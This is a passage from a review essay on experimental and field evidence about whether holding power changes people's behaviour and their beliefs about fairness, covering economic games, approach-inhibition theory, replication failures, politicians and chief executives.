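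Students who then played as dictators lowered the minimum from 22 per cent to 15.8 per cent. They gave away 17.8 per cent on average, compared with the 26.6 per cent people had predicted they would give in the hypothetical choices. In the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse, real offers averaged 35 per cent, almost the same as the hypothetical ones. The proposers' standards did not shift significantly.

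This looks like a change of principle after a selfish act, and the individual answers support that reading. The further students' real choices fell short of what they had said they would do, the more they lowered their standard. But self-deception had limits, as the dictators who gave least lowered their standard considerably but not enough to bring their own transfers within the range they called fair.

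The evidence for an effect of power is much weaker. Students in the receiving role of the dictator game also lowered the minimum they thought a dictator should give, from 26.3 to 20.7 per cent. Their drop of 5.6 points was almost as large as the dictators' 6.2. In the analysis of individual changes, having the active role made no further difference once Rustichini and Villeval accounted for the gap between real and hypothetical choices.

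Lois and Riedl point out that the experiment has no equal-power group. It also has no group that answered the questions twice without playing in between, and Rustichini and Villeval acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of experience. In addition, a student could be a dictator in one game and a responder in the next before answering the second set of questions. The experiment therefore provides evidence that people revise their principles after acting, but not that holding power makes them do so more.

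### Choosing a tax for the group

In *Knowledge, Power, and Self-interest*, Kittel, Kanitsar and Traub (2017) compared what people chose before they knew their stake, when they knew it and could decide alone, and when they needed other people's agreement. The three members of each group started with 100, 67 and 33 tokens. They could tax everyone at a single rate and share the revenue equally, but a quarter of it was lost. A 100 per cent tax left everyone with 50 tokens, so the richest member lost 50, the middle member lost 17 and the poorest gained 17.

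Each participant first chose a rate behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own position. Participants then learned how many tokens they had and chose again as dictators. Finally, the group chatted by computer and voted. At least two members had to enter the same rate, or everyone lost half their tokens. In some groups all three members could talk to one another, while in others two members could talk only to a central "broker".

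Participants chose more selfishly as dictators than they had behind the veil. The comparison shows the effect of their personal stake rather than of power, because in both cases they were choosing a rate for the whole group. When they then voted, they made concessions whose size depended on their place in the network. Voting changed their power, but it also changed what they stood to lose by insisting on their preferred rate. A rich member might agree to a higher tax to avoid losing half their tokens and still think it unfair.

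Kittel and colleagues inferred self-interest from the tax rates participants chose. Because they measured behaviour, their results show that power affects how far people pursue their interests, but not that it changes what they believe is fair.

### A permanent right to punish

Most of the games so far give someone power for a single decision. In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) kept people in the same position for thirty rounds. In each group of four, only one randomly chosen member could punish. Every round, each member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid half a token to every member, so contributing cost the individual but benefited the group.

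If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 40 tokens. If the punisher contributed nothing while the others gave everything, the punisher ended with 50 and the others with 30. A punisher could therefore profit by forcing everyone else to contribute. Punishing cost nothing, and the others could not punish back. Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when a punisher penalised someone who had contributed more than the punisher had.

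More than 80 per cent of punishers did this at least once. That figure may sound worse than it is, because each punisher had up to ninety opportunities over the thirty rounds and a single case was enough to count. The comparison between levels of power is more informative. Some punishers could only remove the advantage of not contributing, while others could reduce anyone's earnings to nothing. Those with the greater power abused it more as the game went on. Letting the group see what each member had contributed substantially reduced abuse among the more powerful punishers, but not among the others.

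Because roles were assigned at random, these results cannot easily be explained by selfish people seeking power. But they concern behaviour, and what is known about the punishers' beliefs fits Acton better than John Stuart Mill. Hoeft and Mill cite their own 2019 work, in which punishers in the same setting judged it unacceptable to punish contributions above their own. If the punishers in this experiment thought the same, many of them were breaking a rule they recognised.

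### Unequal votes on a committee

Power can also make people behave worse without changing their principles or their stake in the outcome. *Costly Voting in Weighted Committees* (Maaser and Stratmann, 2021), a working paper from Aarhus University, describes an experiment in which committees of five voted on whether to deceive an outsider when recommending one of two projects. If the outsider followed the misleading recommendation, every committee member would get more money and the outsider would get less.

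In one version, each of the five members had one vote. In another, two members had two votes each. In a third, one member had three votes and the others had one each. A simple majority of the votes decided the outcome. Participants served in different positions, and all members of a committee stood to gain the same amount, so those with more votes had no more at stake.

Maaser and Stratmann's model assumes that members feel guilty only if they vote for deception and the committee adopts it. Each would like the money but would prefer someone else to cast the guilty vote. Let g be the gain and x the guilt. P₁ is the chance that deception passes if the member supports it, and P₀ is the chance that it passes anyway. Supporting it is worth (g − x)P₁ and opposing it is worth gP₀, so the member supports it when

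x < g(1 − P₀/P₁)

Suppose that, in the committee where one member has three of the seven votes, every other member supports deception with a probability of one half. With the strong member's support, deception passes unless all four of the others oppose it, so P₁ is 15/16. Without it, all four would have to agree, so P₀ is 1/16. The strong member will therefore accept guilt worth up to 93 per cent of the gain. For a member with one vote, the two chances are 9/16 and 7/16, and the limit is only 22 per cent, because that member can more easily rely on the others to pass the deception.

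As predicted, people were more likely to support deception when they had more than one vote. Support was almost nine percentage points higher when they had two votes than when they had one and others on the committee had two. It was six points higher when they had three votes than when they had one. This is evidence about how people act, and the model explains it without any change in what they believe is right.

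The pattern was reversed for whole committees. Misleading recommendations were most common when each member had one vote, although the basic model had predicted the opposite. Maaser and Stratmann suggest that people find an immoral choice easier when the others have the same influence. Dividing power equally may weaken each member's sense of responsibility, so a committee of equals need not behave better than one with a dominant member.

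### How easily the weak can resist

A right to decide gives less power if other people can penalize its use. *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With* (Gordon and Puurtinen, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 256 students in Finland, split into 64 groups of one proposer and three responders who stayed together for 20 rounds. Each round, the proposer divided 100 points and could keep up to 70. Responders could each put up to 10 points into a pot that gave them a chance of wiping out the proposer's share for that round. They lost those points even if the attempt failed, so each had a reason to let the others contribute.

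The formula linking the size of the pot to the chance of success varied between groups, making resistance easy, moderately easy, hard or impossible. Proposers divided the points more equally when resistance was easy or moderately easy. They did so from the start, before responders had rejected anything, which suggests they were responding to the threat itself. Responders who faced hard resistance became more willing to accept unequal offers as the game went on.

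Despite the paper's title, these findings mainly concern behaviour. A proposer who shares more under threat may have the same view of fairness as one who keeps 70 points. Responders who stop fighting may have decided that resistance is not worth it. Lois and Riedl found that what weak participants accepted differed from what they called fair.

### Powerful people who know better or hold back

Otto and Bolle provide the most direct evidence against the idea that powerful people come to believe their own excuses. The managers in their experiment favoured themselves and admitted that it was unfair. People with higher incomes did give higher fairness scores, but Otto and Bolle found no sign that people generally thought it fairer to earn more than their peers than to earn less. That difference would be expected if managers had come to believe that they deserved a larger share than others.

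Some people with more choices than others seem to give up money to make up for their advantage. *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions* (Chlaß, 2026) includes a 2010 experiment with a buyer and a seller. The buyer knows what the seller's good is worth and can offer any price from 0 to 10. The seller doesn't know the value and can only accept or refuse. Buyers compensated sellers for having so little choice, and sellers who were not compensated enough refused the offer, which left both with nothing. Chlaß linked these departures from narrow self-interest to two measures of how much people value equal opportunities.

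A later experiment by Robert Sugden and Mengjie Wang, published in 2020, found no such compensation. In a card game, players who could replace their cards more often than their opponents did not hold back from using this advantage. Both sides then destroyed some of each other's winnings in a second game. Chlaß argues that this experiment did not isolate unequal opportunity, because people may object to the unequal expected winnings rather than the unequal choices if extra replacement cards improve a player's chances, and the extra cards are not really opportunities if they don't. The second game also gave the losers of the first more options than the winners, and 32.5 per cent of those losers chose not to start taking from their opponent.

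People who believed that having more power entitled them to more would be unlikely to offer this kind of compensation. However, Chlaß's evidence comes from offers and refusals, not from statements about fairness, and buyers had a selfish reason to be generous because the seller could refuse. Chlaß also reports that later work with Gerhard Riener, which separated the right to decide from access to information, found no evidence that people tried to compensate others for knowing less.

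## How holding power changes attention, feeling and moral reasoning

In the experiments described so far, people with more power often took more, and some also came to think that a larger share was fair. These experiments recorded what people took and what they called fair, so they provide little evidence of how power changes people's thinking. In 2003, the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed an explanation, the approach-inhibition theory, which has guided much of the research on power since.

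### Approach and inhibition

According to Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a summary of the 2003 article, Keltner and colleagues defined power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. They distinguished power from status, the respect others grant, and from authority, which comes with a formal role.

According to the theory, powerful people have more rewards within reach and fewer people who can stop them. This activates approach, a general readiness to go after what one wants, so they feel better, notice opportunities more, judge quickly by rules of thumb and act with less restraint. People with little power face more threats and constraints, which activates inhibition, so they feel worse, watch for danger, think more carefully and adapt their behaviour to the people around them.

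Keltner and colleagues cited evidence that powerful people took second helpings more readily, ate more messily, and judged other people's attitudes less accurately. Powerful people also tended to attribute the situation of the powerless to the personal qualities of the powerless. In the US Supreme Court, justices who wrote for a minority reasoned in more complex ways than justices who wrote for a unanimous court. This difference could also arise because only the minority justices had an opposing opinion to answer.

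The theory could help explain a self-serving view of the common good, because power might make motivated reasoning easier. Someone focused on rewards might find a convenient argument sooner, and someone thinking quickly might not notice how weak it is. But loosened restraint could equally lead people to take what they want without any argument. Power would then corrupt their conduct, as Acton described, without changing their beliefs.

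### More feeling than thought

Tyler Sabey and colleagues tested the theory in *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 1,712 effect sizes from 813 separate samples, with 269,534 participants in all. They concluded that the evidence supported the theory well. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, quicker and more automatic thinking, more positive emotion and less restrained behaviour. It was also associated, more weakly, with fewer of the corresponding signs of inhibition. Power seemed to affect behaviour indirectly, mostly through emotion but also through attention and thought.

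Sabey said that researchers, himself included, had commonly thought of power in terms of cognition. In *Why power makes people bolder*, a 2026 article from his university's W. P. Carey School of Business, he summed up the finding as "We feel more than we think." Powerful people reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without power reported more fear, nervousness and distress.

The role of emotion could support or weaken Mill's claim. People who feel confident and unthreatened may act on their wishes without first persuading themselves that everyone will benefit. But Neuber suggested that people judge a rule partly by how it would feel from their own position. If so, a pleasant feeling could become part of the judgment.

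The meta-analysis can't settle whether power distorts people's view of the common good, because none of its outcomes was a belief about fairness or the common good. A person can pay close attention to rewards and still know what an impartial judge would say. Many of the pooled studies also share weaknesses that a large sample doesn't remove, such as asking people to remember having power instead of giving them any. In studies that measured power and emotion without manipulating either, good feelings may have helped people gain power.

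Sabey also compared power to caffeine, because it seems to strengthen people's existing tendencies. People with power were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive, take risks and commit sexual harassment. If this is right, the effect of power on judgment depends on who holds it. Someone whose idea of fairness already favours their own side might favour it more, while someone who habitually thinks of others might become more generous. Experiments that assign power at random would then measure only the average effect across both kinds of person, and real institutions don't choose their leaders at random.

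### Leaders with more followers or more options

Few experiments on this theory have looked at moral reasoning. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues did so with 445 business students in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, published online in 2019. They randomly assigned 177 of the students to be leaders and kept 149 of these in the main analysis. Leaders had one or three followers, which varied how many people depended on them, and could choose among three or four payouts, which varied how much freedom they had to impose their will.

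| Payout option | Leader receives | One follower receives | Each of three followers receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | €11.00 | €9.50 | €9.50 |
| Generous | €10.50 | €10.50 | €10.50 |
| Selfish | €13.50 | €6.50 | €8.50 |
| Very selfish (in the four-option version only) | €18.50 | €0.50 | €6.50 |

After reading their options but before choosing one, leaders completed the Defining Issues Test, a standard measure of moral reasoning. The test presented three dilemmas unrelated to the payouts, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. For each dilemma, the leaders rated 12 considerations and ranked the four most important. Their score was the percentage of weight they gave to principles of justice and collective well-being.

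Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, roughly half a standard deviation. Having more payout options made no clear difference to the score, but 51 per cent of leaders with four options chose a selfish one, compared with 25 per cent of those with three. The number of followers had no clear effect on this choice.

Part of the rise in selfish choices may come from the options leaders were given. One of the three options was selfish, compared with two of the four, so choosing at random would have raised the share of selfish choices from 33 to 50 per cent. The extra option also let a leader gain €7.50 over the default instead of €2.50, so, as in Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia's token game, the people with more discretion also had more to gain. The effect was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back leaders from very small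 sessions, who were less anonymous.

The lower reasoning scores matter more for Mill's claim, because the leaders had nothing to gain from the dilemmas. Having followers seems to have changed how they thought about matters outside their own role. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean a self-serving judgment, because people who give more weight to the law or social convention also score lower, even if they gain nothing by it. The experiment found less principled reasoning among leaders of larger groups, but it didn't show that this reasoning favoured their own interests.

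Giurge and colleagues also tested whether having more followers led to less principled reasoning, and whether that in turn led to more selfish choices. They found suggestive evidence of this in an exploratory analysis, but it disappeared when they controlled for more characteristics of the participants. The result is harder to interpret because their selfishness scale scored the default option as less selfish than the generous one.

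An older finding would support Mill more directly if it were reliable. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2009 article by Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel, which reported that powerful people relied more on rules when a decision didn't affect them, but judged by outcomes when the decision would benefit them. Mill described this kind of convenient change of principle. Investigators later found that Stapel had fabricated data in many publications. He may not have invented these results, and his co-author may have collected sound data, but the finding deserves little weight until independent researchers reproduce it.

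### Using oneself as a guide to the group

Powerful people might also mistake their own good for the common good by assuming that others want what they want. In *One for All* (2013), Jennifer Overbeck and Vitaliya Droutman called this self-anchoring, or using oneself as the reference point when judging others. They suggested that power encourages it because leaders often speak for their groups and so get used to treating their own views as representative.

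Suppose a manager estimates how strongly the staff support a plan, on a scale from 0 to 100:

estimate = (1 − w) × evidence about the staff + w × the manager's own view

Here w is the weight the manager gives to their own view. In an invented example, the evidence suggests staff support of 50, and the manager's own support is 80. If w is 0.2, the manager estimates staff support at 56. If power raises w to 0.5, the estimate rises to 65, and the manager sincerely believes that the staff are mostly in favour.

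Self-anchoring differs from motivated reasoning because a manager with no stake in the plan would make the same mistake. But the two can combine. If the manager supports the plan because it would bring a promotion, that personal interest also influences the estimate of what everyone wants. Some self-anchoring is reasonable, since one's own opinion is evidence about what people in a similar position think. To show that powerful people overdo it, researchers need to know what the group actually thinks.

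In the second and most relevant of Overbeck and Droutman's three studies, powerful participants believed that other members of their group shared their attitudes towards group matters. The other two studies concerned traits and emotions. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Presumptuous Power Holder* describes the first study, in which 50 students thought of a group they belonged to and judged which traits described it. Powerful participants recognised a trait as typical of the group faster if they had already said it described themselves, mainly when the trait was negative.

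In the third study, 90 participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or their last trip to the grocery store. They then reported their mood and tried to identify emotions in 36 photographs of people's eyes. Participants in a bad mood who had written about having power were more likely to see negative emotions that weren't there than participants who had written about being powerless. Overbeck and Droutman acknowledged that low power might suppress self-anchoring, rather than high power increasing it.

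*The Power of Projection for Powerless and Powerful People* (Toma, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2017) is a partial test of whether power changes how far people assume that others resemble them. In three studies with 50, 75 and 137 students, participants rated themselves and another person on traits of competence and warmth. Power had no overall effect, but its effect differed between the two kinds of trait. In the first study, each extra point that powerful participants gave themselves for competence went with 0.21 more points for the other person, while powerless participants showed no such link. For warmth, the figures were 0.21 points among the powerful and 0.38 among the powerless.

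The result for competence held in all three studies, but the finding that powerful people projected warmth less was clear in only two. Toma and colleagues think that people project whichever trait their position brings to mind. They asked about an individual's traits, so their studies neither confirm nor refute the finding that powerful people overestimate how much others share their attitudes. But the results make it unlikely that power increases every kind of projection.

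People who hold real power project their opinions onto the public. *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* combined repeated surveys of Swedish members of parliament with surveys of the public, and found that the politicians' beliefs about voters partly reflected their own positions. In an interview in Niskanen Center's *elites misperceive the public*, researchers reported a similar tendency among unelected elites, including lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. But ordinary people make the same mistake, so these findings don't show that power increases it.

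### A failed replication

If power makes people rely on themselves as a guide, it should also make them worse at seeing another person's point of view. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported this effect in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). In one experiment, participants drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who felt powerful were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly from their own side and backwards to anyone facing them.

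In another experiment, 42 students wrote about having power or about someone else having power over them. They then read a story about a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague emailed the friend that the restaurant had been "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. The students rated how sincere the friend would find the message, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. Those who had written about having power gave an average of 3.74, compared with 4.84 for the others. The first group seemed to forget that the friend didn't know the meal had been bad.

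Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychology studies and published its results in 2016, ran the restaurant experiment again with 2,969 participants, most of them students. The two groups averaged 3.75 and 3.80. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.04 to 0.10), compared with 0.77 in the original. The length of the memories participants recounted made no difference, which counts against the idea that they hadn't taken the task seriously. The entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* in FORRT's database of replications lists the attempt as failed.

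The evidence on the forehead experiment is less conclusive. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and adapted it for online participants in the US and Britain. Only the US online group showed a difference in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, but the interval from 0.55 to 1.33 is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

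Despite these results, a 2023 review, *On power and its corrupting effects*, still listed poorer perspective-taking among the possible consequences of power. The failure to replicate weakens one of the simplest explanations of how powerful people could lose sight of other people's interests, though it doesn't refute the whole approach-inhibition theory.

### Remembering power and having it

Like the restaurant experiment, many studies of power use a recall task. Researchers ask one group to write about a time they had power over someone, and another group to write about a time someone had power over them. The task is quick and cheap, and it avoids the ethical problems of giving one participant real power over another. It also reliably leads people to report feeling powerful or powerless.

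Giurge and colleagues point out that participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. They think that openly casting people as managers and subordinates carries the same risk. In their own experiment, they told participants only whether they were leaders or followers, not that some leaders had more power than others.

A remembered episode of power also lacks most of the conditions in Mill's claim. Participants have no continuing right to decide, no subordinates to flatter them, and often nothing to gain from the judgments they make afterwards. Many experiments also compare recalled power only with recalled powerlessness, so any difference could come from the people who have just remembered being powerless. A neutral group, such as the one that wrote about the grocery store, helps to separate the effect of recalling power from the effect of recalling powerlessness.

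Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, compared felt power with actual power in a meta-analysis of 245 samples. Felt power predicted behaviour better. Actual power made people bolder by making them feel powerful. After controlling for that feeling, actual power had no clear direct effect on boldness and was associated with more inhibition. Recall tasks therefore produce the kind of power that better predicts behaviour, but they may exaggerate the effect of a real position because they leave out the duties and risks that make some powerful people cautious.

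Disputes over individual recall studies are hard to settle. When a replication of one such study found no effect on approach compared with a control group, the original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the results largely supported their work, and they attributed the missing effect to a change in the instructions. They may be right, but an effect that depends so much on the wording of a writing task is a poor guide to what years in office do to someone.

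### Helping when others can see

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effects from experiments that gave people a temporary sense of power and then measured helping, donating, cooperation and similar behaviour. The average effect was close to zero, although power should make people less helpful if it makes them more self-interested in general. The average was −0.03 standard deviations in published studies and −0.16 in unpublished ones, and both intervals included zero. Recall tasks and assigned roles produced similar averages.

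The clearest differences came from the situation:

| Situation | Number of effects | Average effect of power, in standard deviations | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others could see the behaviour | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Others could not see it | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Visibility not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |
| Appeal to the helper's own interest | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
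| Appeal to other people's interest | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |

At face value, power made people more helpful when they had an audience and perhaps less helpful when they didn't. This suggests concern for reputation more than a change of belief, since people who sincerely thought they deserved to keep more would have less reason to become generous when someone was watching. Hoeft and Mill found that visibility reduced abuse among the strongest punishers, which fits the same interpretation.

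However, the meta-analysis prints some effects and their intervals with opposite signs. For example, one effect is −0.88, but its interval is 0.62 to 1.14, which would fit an effect of +0.88. Five of the 13 results for unseen behaviour have this error. If those five effects were really positive, the simple average of the 13 would change from about −0.4 to about +0.1. The error is more likely to be in the intervals than in the effects, because two of the five results come from papers whose other results for unseen behaviour are also negative, with matching intervals. Even without this error, the negative average is uncertain because its interval includes zero.

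The meta-analysis may have counted two experiments on visible behaviour twice. Four of its ten results for visible behaviour, including the three largest, come from two unpublished experiments and two published ones that match them in number of participants and proportion of women. The other six results come from two publications and average about 0.6, but five of them also involved an appeal to the helper's own interest. Visibility may therefore matter less than the table suggests, and the benefit to the helper may matter more.

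*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) tried to separate kindness from the pursuit of reputation by studying behaviour that couldn't improve the helper's status. As its title states, power promoted such behaviour more than status did. This counts against the idea that powerful people help only for show. But the paper compares two kinds of high rank, and even a clear increase in helping wouldn't show whether powerful people judge fairly when their interests conflict with everyone else's. Giurge and colleagues cite experiments in which power made people behave less ethically when they would benefit, but more ethically when others would.

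### Sincere promises and later conduct

Some writers think that people evolved a tendency to misjudge how they would use power. In the 1970s, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that self-deception makes it easier to deceive others, because people who believe their own claims show fewer signs of lying. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed this argument in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, applied similar reasoning to power in two 2008 blog posts, *Why Does Power Corrupt?* and *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

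The argument has four steps:

1. In ancestral groups, people were more willing to follow someone who seemed likely to use power for the benefit of all.
2. Someone who sincerely meant to do so would have been more convincing than a liar.
3. Once in power, those who used it for themselves and their relatives tended to leave more descendants.
4. Natural selection therefore favoured people who sincerely expected to rule well and whose motives changed once they had the chance to benefit.

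This goes further than amplification because it predicts that people will misjudge how they would use power, as well as judge with bias once they have it. A would-be ruler could be completely sincere and still rule badly. If this is right, good intentions are weak evidence of how someone will act with much more power than they have ever held.

Some findings fit the hypothesis without testing it properly. The students in Rustichini and Villeval's study were less generous in the dictator game than the earlier hypothetical choices had suggested, but ordinary temptation could explain that too. *Elitism versus Populism* (Bram, 2025) reports five experiments in which local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the opportunity. This suggests that people who seek office aren't the only ones who use power for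 their own benefit, but it doesn't show what the participants would have predicted about themselves.

Accounts given after a scandal are even weaker evidence. Giurge and colleagues quote Andy Fastow, the former chief financial officer of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud: "I thought I was doing a good thing." He may have believed this at the time, but a person explaining a crime has good reason to claim good intentions.

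A proper test would record expectations before anyone had power. Participants would first state in private how much they would leave for a partner, both if they decided alone and if the two had equal rights. Researchers would then draw lots for the two situations and compare each person's forecast with what they did. The hypothesis predicts that

(forecast − amount left when deciding alone) − (forecast − amount left with equal rights) > 0

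Suppose, using invented figures, that people with equal rights expect to leave their partner 50 units and actually leave 47, while people who decide alone expect to leave 45 and leave 25. The first group overestimates what it will leave by 3 units and the second by 20, so having the sole right to decide adds 17 units to the error.

The forecasts would have to be sincere. A small payment for accuracy would help, but a large one would give people a reason to act as they had predicted. Researchers could also ask for a public promise and compare it with the private forecast. If people promised 45 in public but privately predicted 25, they would be lying rather than deceiving themselves. *Power shapes power construal* includes questions about whether powerful people are more likely to pursue self-centred goals or to benefit others. Researchers could usefully adapt these to ask participants about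 themselves.

A further stage could test the second step of the argument by having other participants watch the promises and choose whom to put in charge. If the hypothesis is right, they should prefer people who sincerely overestimate their own fairness to people who make the same promises while privately expecting to break them. Even that result would not show that evolution was the cause, because people might learn from experience that sincere promises win support. Finding the same pattern in societies with very different upbringings and political institutions would make learning a less likely explanation.

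## Officeholders, executives and the advice they receive

Politicians and chief executives have decision rights that last for years, a great deal to gain or lose, and people around them who want favours. Few laboratory experiments can reproduce any of this. But these jobs are not assigned at random, so people who get them may already differ from those who don't. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of research on power, points out that much of the fieldwork does not rule out this selection effect. To do so, researchers need to compare people in power with people who wanted it just as much and did not get it.

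### Politicians who barely won or barely lost

*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark et al., 2016) compared Zambian politicians who had narrowly won an election with others who had narrowly lost. Both groups played games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to repay what someone else has done for you. Holding office made the politicians more reciprocal.

The method is called regression discontinuity. A candidate who wins by 2,000 votes may differ in many ways from one who loses by 2,000. But when a handful of votes decides the result, luck plays a large part, and the two candidates should on average be similar people. The estimate is then

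effect of office = average reciprocity of narrow winners − average reciprocity of narrow losers

Suppose, with invented figures, that officeholders return 45 per cent of what another player sends them and ordinary citizens return 35 per cent. The ten-point gap could come from holding office or from the kind of person who runs for it. If candidates who narrowly won return 45 per cent and those who narrowly lost return 41 per cent, holding office accounts for four of the ten points, and the other six reflect differences between candidates and ordinary citizens.

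This is the best evidence in this section that real power changes people, because it largely separates the effect of holding office from differences in who wins it. But the estimate applies to candidates in close races, and someone with a safe seat might change more or less. Officeholders also gain a public role and daily practice in making deals, so the power to make decisions may not be the cause. Losing may also make candidates less willing to return favours, which would explain part of the difference between winners and losers.

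Reciprocity can be good or bad for the public. Enemark and colleagues note that most political exchanges depend on it, including vote trading in legislatures, help for constituents and bribery. If a councillor supports a colleague's clinic in return for help with a road, both districts may be better off. But when a councillor repays a contractor's gift with an overpriced contract, the cost falls on taxpayers who took no part in the exchange. Both are reciprocity, so measuring it doesn't show which kind of exchange took place.

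In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had citizens in northern Mozambique play a game in which they could send bribes to their actual political leaders. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had observed appropriating community money, and those leaders were likely to return the favour. This behaviour partly reflected the kind of trust that a standard trust game measures. The study did not compare leaders with similar people who had failed to become leaders, so it doesn't show whether office made them corrupt.

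Neither study measured what the politicians thought was fair. Officeholders may come to see their debts to supporters as duties, so that repaying them feels like integrity even when the public loses. But a politician who knows that a contract is overpriced would make the same choices in these games.

*Politicians Institutional Incentives And Citizen Welfare* (Iversen, 2024) describes dictator games played by politicians and non-politicians. When the players were anonymous, they gave away about 1 per cent of the money on average, and 87 per cent of politicians and 93 per cent of non-politicians gave nothing. When they dealt with the other person individually and visibly, they gave between 33 and 35 per cent on average, and 26 per cent of politicians and 19 per cent of non-politicians gave nothing.

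The similarity between the groups doesn't prove that office has no effect, because unusually generous people could have entered politics and then become more selfish. The difference between anonymous and visible play was larger than the difference between the groups. This suggests that few players, whether or not they held office, believed that keeping everything was fair, although personal contact may have made them more generous as well as more concerned about their reputations.

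### Chief executives and their performance measures

Chief executives can sometimes influence how others judge their work. Their pay often depends on several measures, such as profit and the company's share price. Morse, Nanda and Seru (2011) argue in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* that some powerful chief executives get their boards to put more weight on whichever measures turn out better.

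In a simple version with two measures,

performance score = w × profit score + (1 − w) × share-price score

where w is the weight on profit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the profit score is 120 and the share-price score is 80. With equal weights, the performance score is 100. If the board raises w to 0.8 after seeing the results, the score becomes 112. The company has performed no better, and a board could have defended either weighting at the start of the year.

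In a model by Morse and colleagues, powerful executives exploit their better information and the obscurity of their contracts in "rigging" their pay. Using US data, the researchers estimated that this accounted for at least 10 per cent of the sensitivity of chief executives' pay to performance.

Wan (2013), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, disputes that power is the cause. Wan objected that almost all firms change their incentive contracts afterwards, not only those with powerful chief executives, and that the original analysis attributed the average change to power. In an invented example of this error, three executives have power scores of 1, 2 and 3, and each gains 4 points when the board changes the weights, so power makes no difference. But a statistical model that forces the gain to start at zero and rise in proportion to power will estimate a gain of about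 1.7 points for each unit of power.

Wan added that changing the weights can be consistent with a well-designed contract. For example, a board might learn during the year that a measure had become less informative. Morse and colleagues replied in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs* that good contract design can't explain why firms lost value when their contracts shifted in this way. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that the changes served shareholders, but it is weaker support for the claim that CEO power caused them, since a firm in trouble might both lose value and revise its contracts, whoever runs it.

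Even if Morse and colleagues are right, the study does not separate the effect of power from that of selection. Boards don't give power to executives at random, and people who are good at negotiating their pay may also be good at acquiring power. The findings suggest that the standards used to judge a person can shift in that person's favour, but not that the person's beliefs shift too. An executive might sincerely come to believe that the share price mostly reflects investors' mood, or might ask for more money and find an argument for it. It is also unclear whether the US negotiators who chose convenient school districts for comparison were sincere.

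Private interviews could help show whether executives believe in the measures they favour. Researchers could ask them which measures are fairest before the year's results are known, and again afterwards. They could also ask how to judge the head of another company with the opposite results, much as Konow had the dictators in his experiment divide money between strangers. An executive who had come to believe that profit is the right measure should apply it to the other company's head too.

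### How politicians read evidence

Judging a public policy fairly requires reading the evidence correctly, including evidence that favours the other side. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested whether politicians do this, using survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians saw figures on two suppliers of a public service, such as schooling, rehabilitation after surgery or road maintenance, and said which had performed better. The figures supported only one answer, but some politicians also learned that one supplier was public and the other private, and many of them had strong views on public versus private provision.

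The politicians often misread figures that contradicted their attitudes. Those who favoured public provision were more likely to make a mistake when the private supplier had done better, and the reverse held for supporters of private provision. Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to weaken this tendency. In a third experiment, they varied the amount of information while keeping the suppliers' relative performance the same. Prior attitudes mattered more when there was more information, perhaps because it gives people more to choose from.

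These results don't show that politicians are worse than anyone else. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports that ordinary voters gave largely the same results. For amplification, the relevant quantity is the difference in bias:

bias = share correct when the figures suit one's attitude − share correct when they do not

Suppose, as an invented example, that politicians scored 90 and 60 per cent and voters scored 85 and 55. Both groups would have a bias of 30 points, even though the politicians made fewer mistakes. The Danish results look more like this example than like amplification.

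Later work did find a difference between politicians and voters. *Biased by Design?*, a summary of research by Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan, reports that both groups misread information that challenged their attitudes, but that politicians were more resistant to attempts to reduce the bias. One attempt required participants to justify their answers, and politicians who had to do so relied more on their attitudes and less on the figures.

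This is troubling because having to justify a judgment is supposed to help correct it, as it did in the experiments Kunda reviewed. But politicians justify themselves as part of their job, usually by defending a position they already hold. Asking them for reasons may prompt them to do the same, and an experienced debater can find a respectable reason for most conclusions.

None of these experiments separates the effects of holding power from the effects of selection. People with firm opinions and a talent for argument may be more likely to enter politics, and they may have responded in the same way before they held office. Comparing narrow election winners with narrow losers, as was done in Zambia, could address this. The politicians also did not stand to gain personally from the answers. The experiments concern motivated reasoning in support of a political view, which need not be self-serving.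 Some people may also choose an answer that supports their side without believing it when there is no penalty for being wrong.

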